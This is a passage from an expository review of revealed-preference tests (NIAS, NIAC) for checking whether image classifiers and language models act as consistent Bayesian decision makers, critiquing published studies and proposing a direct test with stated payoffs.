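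Suppose state 1 has a probability of 0.6, and let $x$ be worth 1 and $y$ nothing. With three actions, the decision maker learned the state even though $c$ would have guaranteed $x$ without any information. With two actions, learning the state would have raised its payoff from 0.6 to 1, but it didn't learn it. The information would have to cost nothing in the first problem and at least 0.4 in the second. In general, swapping the information between the problems raises the total payoff by

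$$\mu(2)\,[U(x)-U(y)],$$

which is positive whenever state 2 is possible and the decision maker prefers $x$. No utility function or prior can avoid the violation.

### Searching for a utility

With more actions and states, a computer has to do the search. The observer treats the utilities $u_m(a,\omega)$ and the information costs $K(m)$ as unknowns and looks for values that satisfy all the inequalities at once. The inequalities for NIAS are linear in the utilities, because the observed frequencies only multiply them by known numbers. The inequalities for costly learning are

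$$\sum_a\max_b\sum_\omega P_n(a,\omega)\,u_m(b,\omega)-K(n)\;\le\;\sum_{a,\omega}P_m(a,\omega)\,u_m(a,\omega)-K(m).$$

The maximum on the left isn't linear, but the observer can replace it with an extra unknown that must be at least as large as each option. The search is then a *linear program*, which standard software solves quickly. To exclude indifference, the observer can limit the utilities to between 0 and 1 and maximise the total amount by which the NIAS inequalities hold. If the maximum total is zero, only indifference fits the data.

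The problem is linear if the observer knows the prior. If the prior is unknown, so is the joint frequency $\mu(\omega)P(a\mid\omega)$, and the program has to multiply the unknown prior by the unknown utility. Caplin and Dean note that data can still violate the conditions, but the conditions are harder to check. For a classifier with a labelled test set, the labels supply the prior.

The observer may also not know how the utilities in different problems compare in scale, in which case each problem needs its own unknown multiplier. In *Unifying Revealed Preference and Revealed Rational Inattention*, Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy show that NIAC is the special case in which all the multipliers equal 1, and that letting them vary gives a weaker condition. In the ball-guessing task, for example, reward sizes can't be compared across problems under the weaker condition, so even data in which accuracy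 falls as the reward rises would pass.

### Image classifiers

Krishnamurthy's interest in unknown utilities comes partly from radar. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) describes a drone whose operators want to know whether an enemy radar is adapting its behaviour to some goal. They don't know the goal, but they can change the radar's problem in a known way by moving the drone, and then watch how the radar responds. The drone's movements play the role that prices play for a shopper.

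Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Rationally Inattentive Utility Maximization for Interpretable Deep Image Classification*, applied NIAS and NIAC to networks that sort photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes. They used five designs that were already several years old (LeNet, AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet-50 and Network-in-Network). For each design and each of three training schedules, they compared 20 networks trained for between 10 and 200 passes through the data. They treated each network as a separate decision problem with its own utility function. Each search therefore had 2,020 unknowns, made up of 100 utilities and one cost for each of the 20 networks.

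All the networks passed. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy measure the passing margin as the largest amount by which all the inequalities can hold at once, divided by the average squared size of the utilities. The margin averaged 0.0087 and ranged from 0.0030 for a set of LeNet networks to 0.0149 for a set of Network-in-Network ones. They call these margins large and conclude that the model is a robust fit.

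But the networks could not have failed, because each had its own utility function. Let $\gamma_a$ be the revealed posterior of action $a$ for one network, and give that network the utilities

$$u(a,\omega)=2\gamma_a(\omega)-\sum_{\omega'}\gamma_a(\omega')^2 .$$

This rewards each action as though it were a forecast of its own revealed posterior, scored by squared error. At any belief $\gamma$, the expected utility of $a$ is

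$$\sum_\omega\gamma(\omega)^2-\sum_\omega\big(\gamma(\omega)-\gamma_a(\omega)\big)^2 .$$

The first term is the same for every action, so the best action is the one whose revealed posterior is closest to $\gamma$. NIAS therefore holds. Let the cost of any information structure be the average of the first term over its posteriors. Expected utility minus this cost is never positive, and is zero for the network's revealed information structure. The same cost function works for every network, so NIAC holds too.

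Any 20 tables of choices would therefore pass, even random ones. So would a network that labelled every cat a dog and every dog a cat, with a utility function that rewarded the swap. The margin is positive whenever the revealed posteriors differ, so it mainly measures how distinct they are. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy come close to this interpretation in a footnote, where they write that the measure is zero for uniform choices and reflects how informative the networks' choices are. The margin also depends on the units, since under their definition halving every utility and cost doubles it.

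They also ran a stricter version, in which all 20 networks share one utility function but each has its own multiplier on the cost of information. The networks passed again, but with an average margin of 0.0004. This test can fail, though only because of NIAS. A network that learned less can always be described as one for which information cost more. To see this, let $V_k$ be the expected utility of network $k$. The condition on learning is

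$$V_j-V_k\le\lambda_k\,[K(j)-K(k)].$$

If we set $K(k)=V_k^2/2$ and $\lambda_k=1/V_k$, this becomes $(V_j-V_k)^2\ge 0$, which is always true.

The remaining requirement is that a single utility function satisfy NIAS for all 20 networks. A function that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one meets it if most of the weight each network puts on "truck" falls on actual trucks, and likewise for every other class. Any reasonably accurate classifier meets this condition, so the result shows that the networks could recognise the photographs, but it isn't evidence that they balanced accuracy against a cost of learning.

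Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy also tested whether their model could predict how accurately networks would classify images. They trained networks on images with 11 levels of added noise, inferred a utility function at each level, and interpolated between neighbouring levels to predict accuracy at the midpoints. For each design, the average error was between 2.7 and 4.1 percentage points, and the largest error for any class was 5.9. Unlike the pass, these predictions could have failed. But accuracy probably changes little between neighbouring noise levels, so the predictions should be compared with a simple average of the two known accuracies. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy don't report that comparison. A later version by Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Jain, *Interpretable Deep Image Classification using Rationally Inattentive Utility Maximization*, extends the work to about 500 experiments on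 five designs and reaches the same conclusion.

### Language-model agents

Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025; first appeared in 2024) applied the same method to language models in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Bayesian Social Learning Based Interpretable Models*. In one example, an agent built on Meta's LLaMA model sorted online comments into six levels of hate speech. The data were 200 pairs of true and assigned levels. There are 36 possible pairs, and the test needs at least two decision problems, so the observations were spread over at least 72 combinations, with fewer than three for each on average.

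In the other example, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o-mini read Amazon product reviews. The state was whether the product was good or bad, judged by its average rating from at least 1,000 customers. The model's action was a set of yes-or-no answers about whether the review recommended the product, praised its durability and said it met expectations. Each star rating, from one to five, counted as a separate decision problem.

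Jain and Krishnamurthy conclude that the agents behave like utility maximisers with costly information. The main text charts the inferred utilities but gives no numerical values for the margins. Each decision problem again had its own utility function, so these agents could not have failed the test either.

The star ratings raise a further difficulty. NIAC requires everything except the payoffs to stay the same, but changing the rating changes the evidence and leaves the payoffs alone. A one-star review probably contains different clues from a five-star one, and bad products presumably get more one-star reviews, so the prior changes too. Jain and Krishnamurthy find that the inferred utilities hardly differ between good and bad products for one-star reviews, and differ more as the rating rises. This could mean that the model's utility function varies with the rating, or equally that one-star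 reviews of good and bad products read much the same. The questions were also about the review, so even perfect answers might reveal little about the product's quality.

### Choosing one utility from the set

When many utility functions fit, Krishnamurthy advises reporting the whole set and calls a single estimate "not useful". For a shopper, any increasing transformation of a utility function explains the same purchases. Expected utility allows fewer transformations, but the detector's range of 1.5 to 20.25 shows how wide the remaining set can be. Using the result may still require a single function, and both applications offer a way to choose one.

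Jain and Krishnamurthy mainly use the *max-margin* utility, which satisfies the inequalities by the widest possible margin. In the hate-speech example, this utility was highest for correctly identifying the most toxic comments. They take this to show what the agent values most, but warn that a max-margin utility may not be close to the true one.

The detector example shows how arbitrary the choice can be. Suppose the two error costs must add up to a fixed amount, and we maximise the smaller of the two NIAS margins. If we average each margin over the parts with that action, as in both applications, the chosen cost of a missed fault is about 3.5 times that of a false alarm, which puts the threshold halfway between the two revealed posteriors. If we instead weight each margin by how often the detector took the action, the chosen ratio is 9. This equals the ratio of sound parts to faulty ones,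 and the rule would give the same result for every informative detector on this line. If the maker had actually used a ratio of 5, both answers would be wrong.

Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy look for the *sparsest* utility, the one with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that pass the test. In their results, it gives a value only to correct answers, with a separate number for each class. For VGG16 under the first training schedule, the number was 170.69 for trucks and 1.43 for ships, and they conclude that the network prioritised trucks about 100 times more than ships. Under the second schedule, trucks got 11.90 and ships 145.99. The second schedule differed only in halving the step size every 30 passes through the data instead of every 20. This change seems unlikely to have reversed the network's priorities.

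The utility numbers can vary so much because the inequalities allow a wide range of values. Suppose 80% of the photographs a network calls trucks are trucks and 2% are ships, while 80% of those it calls ships are ships and 2% are trucks. NIAS then allows correctly labelling a truck to be worth anything from a fortieth to 40 times as much as correctly labelling a ship. This range is wider for more accurate networks, so the chosen utility depends more on the rule for choosing it.

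### Inferred utility or training loss

Caplin, Martin and Marx take an algorithm's utility from its training loss. Jain and Krishnamurthy argue for inferring the utility when a company uses a model that somebody else built. Such a company could guess at a cost function from its knowledge of the field, but Jain and Krishnamurthy want a more systematic method. They agree that a company that designs its own agent can set the utility directly, so the disagreement is mainly about models built by others.

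A large advantage of using the training loss as the utility function, where it is available, is that the system can fail the test. If an engineer trained the detector with equal penalties for both errors, its failure of NIAS is a sign that something went wrong. An observer who inferred the utility would find no violation and would conclude that the detector's utility function makes a missed fault at least 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Likewise, an overconfident classifier fails under cross-entropy, but under an unrestricted utility function its overconfidence can look like a preference for extreme scores.

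The training loss describes what the engineer asked for, which may differ from the factory's goals. A language model used to sort reviews may have no training loss for that job. In such cases the observer has to infer something about the utilities, but this can be much less than a whole table of them for every problem.

One option is to assume a family of utility functions with only one or two unknown numbers. Suppose an observer knows that the X-ray network was trained on weighted cross-entropy but doesn't know the weight. If 1.27% of the images with a score of 0.10 show pneumonia, the weight must be about 0.9. Every other group of images must then imply the same weight, so with ten groups, one can be used to estimate the weight and the other nine to test it. Rambachan's test of judges likewise restricts the unknown weights without fixing their values.

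The observer can also keep one utility function across all the problems and change the available actions or the rewards in a known way, as Caplin and Dean do with their prizes. A user who can't retrain a language model can still change which answers it may give, or tell it the penalty for each kind of error. The model may not respond to stated penalties as it would to real ones, so the observer would also be testing the assumption that it does. If the model can also report its beliefs, the observer no longer has to infer both beliefs and utility from its choices alone.

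## Testing language models that can be asked for their beliefs

Suppose the factory uses a language model to decide which parts to flag, based on inspectors' notes. The factory can also ask the model how likely each part is to be faulty. The detector's flags revealed only an average belief for each action, but a language model can output a probability for every part, which the observer can compare with the model's action and with whether the part is actually faulty.

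The utility function is harder to identify, however, because none of the model's training losses includes the factory's cost of a missed fault. A tester can write a payoff table into the prompt and assume that the model adopts it, or infer the payoffs from the model's choices and stated beliefs. The previous section's experiments on language-model agents used only actions, so they had less evidence for inferring payoffs.

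Either way, the stated probability is only another piece of output. A model might state one probability and act as though it believed another.

### Two conditions on stated beliefs

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, work out what must hold if a model's stated probabilities are the beliefs behind its actions. They don't assume a known utility function or exact maximisation. Their agent chooses each action $a$ with some probability $q_a$, and picks these probabilities to maximise

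$$\sum_a q_a\sum_\omega\gamma(\omega)\,u(a,\omega)-C(q),$$

where $\gamma$ is its belief and $C$ is a strictly convex penalty. The penalty allows for some randomness, so the agent may take better actions more often without always taking the best one. It can also represent a reluctance to depart from a default way of behaving. The utility may depend on the action and the state but not on the evidence, because otherwise any behaviour would fit.

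One condition is that the action carries no information about the truth beyond what the stated probability provides. Suppose a model states a 30% chance of illness for each of 100 patients, of whom 30 are ill. It diagnoses illness in 40 of them, and 20 of those are ill, compared with 10 of the other 60. The illness rate is 50% among the patients it diagnosed as ill and about 17% among the rest, although it stated the same probability for both groups. Its diagnoses must therefore have depended on something other than the stated probability.

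The other condition is that choices shift in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. With two states, let $d_a=u(a,1)-u(a,0)$ be the extra value of action $a$ when the patient is ill. Then

$$\sum_a q_a(p)\,d_a$$

must not fall as the stated probability of illness $p$ rises. The proof resembles the one for NIAC. If the agent swapped the choice probabilities it uses at two beliefs, the total penalty would stay the same, so the swap can't raise total expected utility. With more than two states, the condition applies to every cycle of beliefs.

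Yamin and colleagues prove that the two conditions are also sufficient if the penalty only has to be convex, not strictly convex. Neither condition requires the probabilities to be accurate, whereas the Caplin–Dean tests assume that beliefs follow from the true frequencies. A model that doubled every risk and acted on the doubled figures could therefore satisfy both conditions.

The conditions are lenient in other ways too. A model that always deferred to a doctor would satisfy both, whatever probabilities it stated, because its action would never vary. A model that diagnosed illness *less* often as its stated probability of illness rose could also satisfy them, because the utility function is unrestricted.

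### How often the conditions failed

The experiment used four diagnostic tasks. The tasks on structural heart disease and diabetes used patient records, while those on fever and on colic in crying infants used probability models that a paediatric expert built. For 200 patients in each task, the models stated the probability of the condition and, in a separate conversation, diagnosed it, ruled it out or deferred. Yamin and colleagues repeated each question five times. They tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Newer models have since overtaken all of these.

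All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first condition in a statistical test of dependence. To measure the size of the failures, Yamin and colleagues trained a random forest, a standard prediction method, to predict illness from the stated probability, with and without the model's action. They kept all five answers about a patient together so that the forest was not tested on patients from its training data. In 8 of the 16 combinations, the 95% interval for the improvement from adding the action was entirely above zero. The improvement averaged 16% for heart disease and 2% for fever.

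| Model | Fall in prediction error from adding the action | Spread of repeated statements | Change when the prompt mentions a scoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 0.110 | 0.108 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 0.089 | 0.070 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 0.091 | 0.095 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 0.097 | 0.218 |

The second condition held up better. In nine combinations the choices clearly shifted with the stated probability. In six others the data fit the condition but were also compatible with no consistent shift. Only Llama on the fever task violated the condition, by a small margin.

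Yamin and colleagues interpret a failure of the first condition as a sign that the model uses information it does not report. Noise in the statements could produce the same failure. When a model answered the same question repeatedly, its stated probability typically varied by about ten percentage points. Suppose it acts on a steady belief of 20% for one patient and 40% for another, but happens to state 30% for both. Its diagnoses will then distinguish between patients with the same stated probability, even though noise is the only cause. Rounding has a similar effect. Recalibrating the stated probabilities did not remove the failures, but recalibration only relabels the statements without adding information. Averaging several statements per patient before running the test would be a better check.

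### Inferring costs from actions and statements

*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), by the same group, estimates the costs behind such decisions. It uses the same four tasks and models, and assigns each model three unknown costs, for a false positive, a false negative and a deferral. If a model states a probability $p$ of illness, the expected cost is $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$ for diagnosing illness, $p\,c_{FN}$ for ruling it out and $c_D$ for deferring.

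If these costs are 1, 4 and 0.5, for example, the best policy is to diagnose illness when its probability is above 50%, rule it out below 12.5% and defer in between. An observer can therefore work out the ratios between the costs from the probabilities at which the model switches actions. Real models don't switch so sharply, so Yamin and colleagues fit a *logit* model, in which the probability of an action is proportional to $e^{-\text{expected cost}}$.

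They then check how often the model took the action that its inferred costs and stated probability imply. For comparison, they repeat the calculation with costs that the model gave when asked. For the last two columns below, they add information to the decision prompt and infer the costs again from the new choices.

| Model | Costs the model gave | Inferred costs | Inferred, with its own probability in the prompt | Inferred, with a cost table in the prompt |
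|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% | 77.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% | 76.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% | 73.7% |

The inferred costs describe the choices much better than the models' own figures do, partly because they were fitted to those same choices. Some choices are also easy to predict. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on the diabetes task, the inferred costs matched 98.6% of decisions and the model's own figures matched none. Yamin and colleagues note that some models almost always deferred. A near-zero deferral cost predicts such a model's choices well but reveals little about how it weighs the two kinds of error. The natural benchmark for these match rates is the share of cases in which the model took its most common action.

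The wording of the prompts also weakens the poor match with the models' own figures as evidence of bad self-knowledge. The prompt about costs asked what the relative costs *should* be in a system for supporting doctors, not what costs the model had been using. A person could answer that question sincerely and still make decisions that imply different costs. The decision prompt asked whether the model *could* make a decision, and "no" was counted as a deferral. A model might answer "no" because it lacks evidence, without weighing any cost.

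The estimates also depend on the stated probabilities. Suppose a model with only two actions diagnoses illness when it believes the probability of illness exceeds 50%, but always states half the probability it believes. An observer would see it switch at 25% and infer that it weights a false negative three times as heavily as a false positive, when it weights them equally. Yamin and colleagues found that random noise that changed the stated probabilities by about 10% on average moved the typical cost ratio by at most 2.5%. A systematic distortion like the halving would not average out in this way.

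### Changing a model's costs by prompt

Yamin and colleagues also put cost tables in the prompt and estimated how far the inferred ratios moved towards the stated ones. The ratios usually moved in the right direction, but often too little or too far. They moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and in 25% with minimal reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 did worse than either. A tester who writes a payoff table into a prompt therefore can't assume the model will adopt it.

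If beliefs and costs are separate parts of the decision, changing one should have a predictable effect. For each cost table, Yamin and colleagues predicted how much the model's losses would fall if it adopted the table and kept its stated beliefs. The predicted and actual reductions had a correlation of 0.56. The correlation rose to 0.91 when they used costs inferred from the new decisions, but the losses they were predicting came from those same decisions.

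Yamin and colleagues also gave the models the true probability of illness and predicted the benefit, assuming the models would value the outcomes as before. The correlation between predicted and actual benefit was −0.26. The models began to defer less, as if deferral had become less attractive. So a prompt meant to change only a model's beliefs can also change how it appears to value the outcomes. This is a problem for any test that holds the utility function fixed while the information varies.

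### Tests that do without statements or the truth

Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, does not ask for stated probabilities and reports a number, $\alpha$, instead of a pass or fail. The probability of choosing an option with expected utility $\eta$ is proportional to $e^{\alpha\eta}$, so $\alpha=0$ means choosing at random and a very large $\alpha$ means almost always choosing the best option. If the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst 0, and two options differ by 0.02 in expected utility, the odds of choosing the better one are about nine to one when $\alpha$ is 110 and less than three to one when $\alpha$ is 52.

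These were roughly the values for GPT-4o at the lowest and highest *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, when it chose between gambles on urns. Its $\alpha$ also fell with temperature when it chose which insurance claims to investigate. Helzner found no clear trend for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in either task. The insurance result for Claude is inconclusive, because the experiment could reliably detect only falls of about 36 or more per unit of temperature, and GPT-4o's fall was about 25.

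Helzner had to estimate the models' beliefs and utilities along with $\alpha$, and the choices reveal little about either. Helzner estimated the beliefs from 32 numerical features of the text the models wrote about each option. With only 30 options in each task, the features could fit any pattern of beliefs across them. A model that avoids uncertain gambles may therefore appear to have either pessimistic beliefs and a high $\alpha$ or more accurate beliefs and a low $\alpha$. So Helzner uses $\alpha$ to compare conditions within an experiment, not to rank models by rationality.

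Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes tests that need neither stated probabilities nor a record of the truth. In the one closest to the Caplin–Dean framework, the model divides a budget between bets at given prices. For example, one ticket pays a dollar if it rains tomorrow and another pays a dollar if it doesn't. Suppose the model buys more rain tickets than dry ones when rain tickets cost twice as much. For a buyer who dislikes risk, this makes sense only if the probability of rain is at least two-thirds. If the model also buys more dry tickets than rain ones when the prices are equal, that makes sense only if the probability of rain is at most a half. No single belief explains both purchases, so the model fails the test whether or not it rains.

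Andrews builds on a theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito, which shows exactly when some fixed belief and some risk-averse utility function can explain a set of such purchases. The test needs no labels, so a computer can generate as many problems as the tester wants. Andrews found no study that had applied this kind of test to a language model.

The two approaches detect different failures. In a desert, a model that is certain of rain every day could pass Andrews's test. It would fail NIAS if a wrong forecast carried a penalty, because it would usually be dry when the model bet on rain. But NIAS lets the information differ from one decision to the next, so it can't detect a belief that changes for no reason. Andrews's test can detect such a change if the model receives no new evidence between purchases.

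### What models do with a stated penalty

Research on when models decline to answer comes closest to a NIAS test with assigned payoffs. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models that a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost $\lambda$ points and an abstention scored zero. Answering is worthwhile if the probability of being right is at least $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, or 91% for a penalty of 10. The researchers varied the penalty up to 100 and also asked the models how confident they were.

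The models hardly responded to the penalty. On HLE, a set of very hard exam questions, with penalties of 10 or more, the ten models' decisions agreed with their stated confidence in 12% to 62% of cases. Explicitly telling the models to use that confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

All ten models had negative average scores at these penalties. Abstentions score zero, so at one or more of the penalties each model's answers must have lost points overall, and it would have scored higher by abstaining every time. Every model therefore violated NIAS relative to the stated payoffs, though Wang and colleagues don't frame their results as a test of NIAS.

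The models' confidence was also too high. When Wang and colleagues applied the correct threshold to the stated confidence, all ten scores improved but remained below zero, the score for never answering. GPT-4.1-mini's confidence, for example, averaged 91% and differed from its accuracy by an average of 84 percentage points. So these models had inaccurate beliefs and also failed to act on them.

Other experiments find a similar gap in games, where the rules fix the payoffs. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) decodes models' beliefs about their opponents from the models' internal activity. It reports that acting on those beliefs would have earned more than the models' actual play in about 95% of games, and that stated beliefs show the same pattern. Reasoning before acting may help. It reduced the estimated loss from acting against decoded beliefs by 37% to 44% in *The belief-action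 gap in language model agents* (2026).

A system that responds poorly to penalties may still use its confidence to decide whether to abstain. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured a system's confidence on questions with no option to abstain, then used it to model whether the system abstained when it had the option. According to *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), earlier studies found that an instruction to abstain, or an added "Unknown" option, could change behaviour more than the size of the penalty did. Training a system on many different thresholds doesn't always correct a poor response to penalties. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier attempt that left the rate of false answers almost the same at every threshold.

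### A direct NIAS test

No published study seems to have set out to test NIAS on a language model with a stated payoff table and a record of the true state in each case. Such a test would be simple to run. The tester needs labelled cases that the model has not seen in training, a short list of permitted actions and a payoff for every combination of action and state. The tester gives the model each case in a new conversation, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones, then counts how often the model chooses each action in each state, as for any classifier. The tester repeats the procedure on the same cases with other payoffs.

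As a hypothetical example, suppose a model reads notes on 1,000 parts, of which 200 are faulty. The prompt sets the cost of a false alarm at 1 and the cost of a missed fault at either 1 or 9:

| Cost of a missed fault | Flagged, faulty | Flagged, sound | Passed, faulty | Passed, sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 50 | 110 | 750 |
| 9 | 100 | 120 | 100 | 680 |

With equal costs, the model satisfies NIAS. Flagging the parts it flags results in a loss of 50, compared with 90 if it had passed them. Passing the rest results in a loss of 110, compared with 750 if it had flagged them. At the higher cost, the model flags more parts, but still too few to satisfy NIAS. Passing the remaining 780 parts results in a loss of 900, while flagging them all would reduce that loss to 680. The difference of 220 has a standard error of about 93, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

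The table alone doesn't show whether the model underestimated the risk or ignored the payoffs. Suppose the tester also asked for the probability of a fault in a separate conversation that didn't mention payoffs. At the higher cost, flagging is right above 10%. Of the 780 passed parts, the model gave 300 a probability above 10%, and 85 of these were faulty. Flagging those 300 would have lost 215 instead of 765. The other 480 included only 15 faulty parts, so passing them was right. The stated probabilities were good enough, but the model failed to act on them. If it had given nearly all 780 parts a probability below 10%, its actions would have matched its stated probabilities, but those probabilities would have been too low.

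A third question can narrow the cause. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) asks for the probability once in a separate conversation and again alongside the decision. If the answer is 20% in the separate conversation and 5% alongside the decision, the decision prompt has shifted the model's belief. If both answers are 20% and the model still passes the part, it has misapplied the costs.

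The share of decisions that match the stated probabilities also needs a benchmark. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) calculates how often a random action would be a best response in each of five games. The rate ranges from 12% in Liar's Dice to 50% in a simple form of poker. Where the models' actions responded to the situation, two of the three models beat chance by 17 and 19 percentage points, and the third did slightly worse than chance. If several actions tie for best under the stated belief, any of them should count as a match, as in the scoring rule of *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026).

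### Wording, randomness and versions

Changing the wording of a prompt can change whether a model passes the test. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that when prompts described the same decision differently, weaker models switched actions at different probabilities. The strongest models showed little of this. A tester should therefore build a separate table for each wording, because a pooled table can pass even when one of the wordings fails. Andrews would also count disagreement between paraphrases as a violation in itself, which is reasonable if the question is whether the model has one stable set of preferences. A factory that will always use the same prompt may need to test only that prompt.

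Mentioning the payoffs can also alter the stated probabilities, which should depend only on the evidence. In Yamin and colleagues' second study, adding a cost table to the question about probability changed Llama's answers by about 0.22, twice as much as they varied when the question stayed the same. This is why the hypothetical test asks for probabilities separately. In preliminary runs, Helzner also found a bias towards options in certain positions, and so presented each problem in three different orders.

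Random sampling of answers can make a well-informed model fail the test. Suppose 50 of 1,000 parts are faulty and the model can identify all of them, but one in ten of its answers is reversed. It then flags 45 faulty parts and 95 sound ones, so if both kinds of error are equally costly, it would have done better to accept every part it flagged. If the reversals are independent, taking the majority of five answers would reduce them to under 1%, and the model would pass the test easily. Which result is right depends on how the factory will use the model. If it will act on a single answer, the failure is real. Yamin and colleagues' conditions, by contrast, already allow for random choice.

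Repeated answers about the same patient don't add independent cases, just as testing several networks on the same parts doesn't. A bootstrap should therefore resample patients, keeping all the answers about each patient together.

Model versions matter most for comparisons between payoff tables. Updating the model between the low-stakes and high-stakes tables can create a false violation of NIAC, just as a change in the mix of subjects can. The tester should run all the tables in mixed order on the same version with the same settings, including the amount of reasoning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) finds that results from revealed-preference tests of language models vary with the prompt, model, version and subject, and recommends treating them as diagnostics of a particular trained system.

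## What a pass or a failure says about beliefs and aims

When a system passes the tests, an observer can describe it as having certain beliefs and minimising a certain loss. The description is worth taking seriously if it does more than restate the choices it was based on.

### The case for the optimiser reading

The X-ray network has almost seven million parameters, but one formula relates its scores to the pneumonia rates, and the only number in it that depends on the training is the known weight on pneumonia. The formula also predicts scores for weights the experiment didn't use. At a weight of 0.8, images with a 10% chance of pneumonia should score about 0.31, and images with a 50% chance should score 0.80.

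The description can also be wrong. An overconfident network would have failed NIAS, and this network did fail NIS. Caplin and colleagues welcome that failure as a sign that their method can rule out an appealing model.

Whether a pass is enough for belief depends on what a belief is. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) contrasts theories on which a belief is an internal representation with theories on which it depends on how something behaves. A pass is very weak evidence of belief on the first kind of theory. On the second it is some evidence, though it covers only one type of decision. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in judging descriptions of something's beliefs by their predictions. For example, a bear hibernates as if it believes that cold weather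 makes food scarce, and this description helps people anticipate what bears will do as the climate changes.

### Objections and the "as if" reply

Very different mechanisms can produce the same table. The factory's detector flagged 150 of 1,000 parts. Of those 150, 60 were faulty, and the detector missed another 40 faulty parts. Suppose the night shift made 150 of the parts, including 60 of the faulty ones. A detector that ignored the scan and flagged everything made at night would then produce the same table. If a missed fault is five times as bad as a false alarm, both detectors pass NIAS.

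The "as if" reply, that the model is only about behaviour, is fair as long as the two detectors behave equally well, as they do in this factory now. A change in conditions can make them perform differently. Suppose the factory repairs the night shift's machines, and the fault rate at night falls to the daytime rate of 4.7%. The second detector still flags 150 parts, but only about 7 are now faulty, so it fails the test. If the first detector still flags 60% of faulty parts and 10% of sound ones, it flags about 28 faulty parts and 95 sound ones, and still passes.

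A second objection is that one added line of code can repair any failure of NIAS. Take a detector that sorts parts by colour, and add a final line that replaces each output with whichever action has the lowest loss. The combined system passes NIAS for that loss, although the sorting has nothing to do with it. Even if the model is meant to describe the whole system, including the final line, the aim may lie entirely in that line, and the pass is then mainly evidence of what the engineer who wrote it wanted.

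When the training loss changed, the X-ray network's scores shifted as predicted. A fixed final line wouldn't have responded to the change, and nobody had added one, but an adjustable constant in the last layer could have produced the shift by itself. Networks of this kind usually have such a constant, and multiplying the odds by 99 only requires adding 4.6 to their logarithm. The shift is therefore good evidence that training minimised the loss, but weak evidence that the loss shaped the rest of the network. NIS and NIAC are more informative here, because relabelling the outputs can't add information that the network failed to learn.

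The recovered beliefs are also averages. If the network's score for an image converts to a 2% chance of pneumonia, the data can show that about 2% of the images with that score have pneumonia, but not that 2% was the right figure for this image. Separate tables for different kinds of case allow the same check on narrower groups, but not on a single case, which either has pneumonia or doesn't. The same limit applies to a human forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain on Tuesday.

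### How much the prior contributes

The assumption that the prior matches the true frequencies is harder to treat as harmless. Suppose the quick-scan detector from the first example comes from a plant where half the parts are faulty. A strong echo there means an 89% chance of a fault, so the detector should flag the part if both kinds of error are equally bad. Now suppose it is moved to a plant where only 10% of parts are faulty. More than half of the parts with strong echoes there are sound. If the detector still flags them, it fails NIAS, even if it applies Bayes' rule correctly to its original prior.

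A wrong prior can also go unnoticed. Suppose a missed fault is four times as bad as a false alarm, and the detector assumes a fault rate of 20% when the true rate is 10%. It calculates a 67% chance of a fault after a strong echo instead of 47%, and 5% after a weak one instead of 2.4%. Both errors leave the probability on the same side of the 20% threshold for raising an alarm, so the detector still passes. The observer then infers that its belief after a strong echo was 47%, when it was 67%.

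The usual defence is that the assumption keeps the theory refutable and that training can justify it. The assumption also does something less obvious, which is to separate beliefs from aims. An optimiser compares actions by the sum

$$\sum_\omega \mu(\omega)\,u(a,\omega).$$

Now take any other belief $\tilde\mu$ that gives every state a positive probability, and rescale the utility in each state:

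$$\tilde u(a,\omega)=\frac{\mu(\omega)}{\tilde\mu(\omega)}\,u(a,\omega).$$

Every product $\tilde\mu(\omega)\,\tilde u(a,\omega)$ equals the original, so every choice stays the same. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) describes this as a fundamental problem of identification. An observer can't infer a belief from choices among bets without further data or an assumption about the utility. An analyst who applies the Caplin–Dean tests with a known loss and a correct prior assumes both the utility and the prior belief, then checks whether the choices are consistent with the two together.

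### Why a failure is ambiguous

If the assumed beliefs and aims don't fit together, the observer can't tell which to reject. With equal losses from both kinds of error, the factory's detector fails NIAS because only 40% of the parts it flags are faulty. It may overestimate the odds of a fault. If each action follows a single signal, multiplying the true odds by anything from 1.5 to 20.25 would explain the flags. The detector may instead estimate the odds correctly but exaggerate the loss from a missed fault by the same factor, or it may have the right beliefs and losses but use a correspondingly low threshold instead of 0.5 in the last step. It would flag the same parts in all three cases.

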